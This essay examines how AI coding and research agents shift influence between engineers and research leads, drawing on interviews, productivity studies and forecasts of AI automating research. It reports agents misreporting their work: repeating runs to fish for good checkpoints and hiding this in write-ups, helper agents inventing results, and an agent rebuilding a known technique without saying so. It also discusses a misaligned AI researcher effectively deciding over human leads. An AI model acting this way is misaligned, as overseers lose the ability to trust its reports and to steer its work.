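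Checking agents' work gets harder as the number of agents grows. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run at least three agents at once at some point each week. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Nobody can read everything three agents produce, so the engineer has to judge which parts are likely to be wrong.

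### Does automation raise the bar?

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 mostly thought that experienced engineers were better at working with AI coding agents. Senior engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and somebody later had to rewrite it. Some teams at the big AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole features alone.

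MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard people have to meet. Employers expected to need fewer juniors within two to five years, and to put more value on strategic judgement and skill at directing AI systems.

These are opinions from 23 interviews. Employers see the code that juniors submit, so their description of the problem deserves more weight than their forecast. The problem may have changed, because agents have improved a lot since 2025. Better agents leave fewer mistakes for senior engineers to catch, although the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

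Experiments on programmers haven't settled whether experience helps. Using data from early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers wouldn't join a larger follow-up because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably missed the people who benefited most. The researchers also couldn't reliably measure how much time people spent when they ran several agents at once.

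METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned each participant an AI model and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. METR had already chosen the goal and the measure of success, as a lead would, so the pilot is evidence that better models speed up well-specified work, but it didn't test whether they help people decide what work to do.

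### An agent runs a whole project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, delegated many of the lead's decisions too. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to write a paper answering it. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the findings. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a major conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits and web access.

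One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. It came from a team that included researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. People kept only a few of the decisions:

| Step | Who did it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The original authors | They gave no hints about promising approaches |
| Setting the budget | The authors and the experimenters | The agent used just over a third of its allowance for the model |
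| Reading earlier work | The agent | The reviewer was impressed, though the agent's paper cited 16 works and the original cited 52 |
| Proposing hypotheses | The agent | They resembled the authors' own first ideas |
| Choosing a method | The agent | It settled on one after 5 hours, having planned 42 hours of exploration |
| Choosing what to test | The agent | It picked the main character traits by hand, with little justification |
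| Programming and running experiments | The agent | It managed this alone, apart from a bug in the software it ran on |
| Criticising drafts | AI reviewers | They found many of the real faults, and the agent mostly responded with caveats |
| Judging the result | One of the original authors | He gave it 2 out of 6, a rejection |

The agent had planned to show that training a model on some traits would also affect its other behaviour. It dropped that claim after one early test found no effect, then used GPU time to confirm the negative result on more models. A fair comparison with a rival method later overturned the paper's main claim. The agent declared the paper finished anyway, though its own AI reviewer still rated it below a weak acceptance. Given an extra day, it tried a new method for nine hours and stopped when the method clearly failed.

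The author did find one of the project's results potentially interesting. Training a model only on the style of harmful answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

The other question was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data that differ from its usual data. The agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction again. It ended up arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap" and gave the paper 1 out of 6.

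The agents did better at engineering than collaborators had predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They failed mainly at decisions a research lead would make, such as whether a small test was enough to rule out an idea. More money might not have helped, since both agents spent less than half of their model allowance.

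Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were grading, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards presenting a failure as a finding. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

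Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea properly.

The standard was also higher than many safety projects need. A team with a backlog of sensible experiments may only want someone to run them well, and an agent that can do all the engineering could help a lot.

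### Getting a known idea to work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored test based on a recent paper about a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper had to invent a technique that worked as well, each with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. But its method slowed training, and a fairer comparison reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

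Both models also exaggerated. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. While working, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant cheating of this kind. They did find five cases of helper agents inventing or misreporting results, and the main agent caught all five. So an engineer can delegate some of the checking, but can't safely assume that an agent's report is honest.

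Newer models make the division between ideas and execution look less clear. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned about the human researchers' technique in training, so they didn't need to invent it, but neither fully solved the task. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the technique, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the original paper, it couldn't match the paper's score.

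This test covered one technique, but it suggests that engineering skill is still needed alongside agents. To get an idea to work, someone has to write working code and also recognise when a bad result comes from a mistake in the setup rather than from the idea. Experienced engineers are good at recognising this.

The strongest models also fall short on more ordinary research work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, including planning research projects. The two best models averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two newer models named in the title and four others, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

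### Evidence from inside the companies

These tests mostly measured whether AI can do a project alone. Inside AI companies, people and agents work together, often with models that outsiders can't use. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers studied performance data on released and unreleased models, along with computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

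In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

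Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the acceleration comes from those extra chips. He uses a model in which:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If a company doubles both its labour (including work done by AI) and its computing power, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would multiply progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. On this account, agents that write code quickly are much less useful to a team without the computing power to run it.

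In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers used agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were contributing code faster and running more experiments. It also said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI didn't say which people, so the report is consistent with engineers choosing more of the projects or with a few leads choosing nearly all of them.

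Staff surveys can also be weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, thought a survey about employees' use of AI provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Its own earlier research had also shown that people have trouble answering such questions accurately, so engineers who feel much faster may be right, but their reports alone don't establish it.

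None of these studies recorded who proposed the projects before and after agents arrived, which would be the most direct evidence on influence.

### Will engineers gain influence?

Agents could give engineers more influence by letting them try their own ideas quickly. An engineer who once had to ask a lead for three weeks to work on an idea can now build a rough version in a day and show the lead the result. But leads can use agents too, and may then need fewer engineers and less of their advice.

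Aghion and Tirole's model of authority helps show when each of these would happen. In the earlier example, an overloaded lead had a 40% chance of learning what the possible projects were worth (*E* = 0.4), and the engineer decided 36% of the time. Suppose agents cut the effort the engineer needs to learn this with probability *e* by a third, from *e*²/2 to *e*²/3. The engineer then does best by choosing *e* = 1.5(1 − *E*). If agents also help the lead investigate, *E* might rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

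| | Before agents | Agents help only the engineer | Agents help both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lead learns the options (*E*) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the engineer learns them (*e*) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lead decides | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Engineer decides | 36% | 54% | 6% |
| No project goes ahead | 24% | 6% | 14% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how engineers can lose influence even when agents make them more productive. In the last column, the lead usually has an answer before the engineer's investigation can matter.

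For now, leads probably won't become that well informed. Many already lacked the time to supervise people, and agents give them more results to check. Agents also aren't reliable judges of which projects are promising. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dismissed reasonable hypotheses after tests that were too small, so a lead who asked agents to assess ten ideas might reject the best ones. An engineer who can explain why a test was too weak would still have a lot of influence over what the team does next.

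AI agents benefit senior engineers more than junior ones. A junior engineer may run more experiments than before, but if they accept whatever the agent produces, they can tell the lead little that the agent couldn't. If employers cut junior jobs, as MATS's interviewees expect, the remaining engineers could have more influence over research goals on average, even though many others would have lost the chance to have any.

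Influence over agendas and budgets is more likely to become concentrated. When programming was slow, a shortage of engineers limited how many projects a team could attempt. If agents remove that limit, computing power matters more, and leads and executives decide who gets it. OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get the chips it wanted even with two famous leaders, and an engineer with a good idea and a dozen agents has a weaker claim to computing power than those leaders had.

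### If AI replaces the leads too

So far, people's advantage over agents has been largely in judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that advantage to disappear soon. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses separate milestones for replacing engineers and researchers. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

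In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even the member of the group who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They tried several methods:

| Method | Forecast |
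|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI | February 2027 |

METR's report influenced the group most. The group interpreted it as giving a figure of 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling if the shares multiply (2^0.8 is about 1.7). If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is under half, the same calculation gives a figure below about 1.4 (2^0.5), and the forecast should be later. The methods also aren't independent, because several rely on what Anthropic and its staff report about the company.

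The full model also fits the experiments poorly. It usually reproduces the 1.7-fold acceleration only if AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested that summer were clearly worse than that. But those agents used older public models, and Anthropic's internal models may have much better judgement.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a similar forecast by Benjamin Todd, whose 2021 review made the original claim about engineers' influence. Todd projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. If that happens, whether a person is a lead or an engineer will matter much less than it does now.

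People could still keep the formal authority to approve or stop a project. But if a human lead learned the options only 10% of the time and an AI researcher 90% of the time, then in Aghion and Tirole's model the lead would decide 10% of the time and the AI 81%. The lead could expect 91% of their best possible payoff if the AI wanted exactly what they wanted (α = 1), but only about 26% if the AI's aims were mostly different from theirs (α = 0.2).

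The model was made for people, so applying it to AI is only a rough analogy. A low α in a human engineer might mean a preference for projects that are fun to build, but in an AI researcher it would mean misalignment, and the lead would be relying on that same AI's advice about how to fix the problem. Lifland and colleagues don't think AI companies are on track to align a system like this, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown before anyone builds one.
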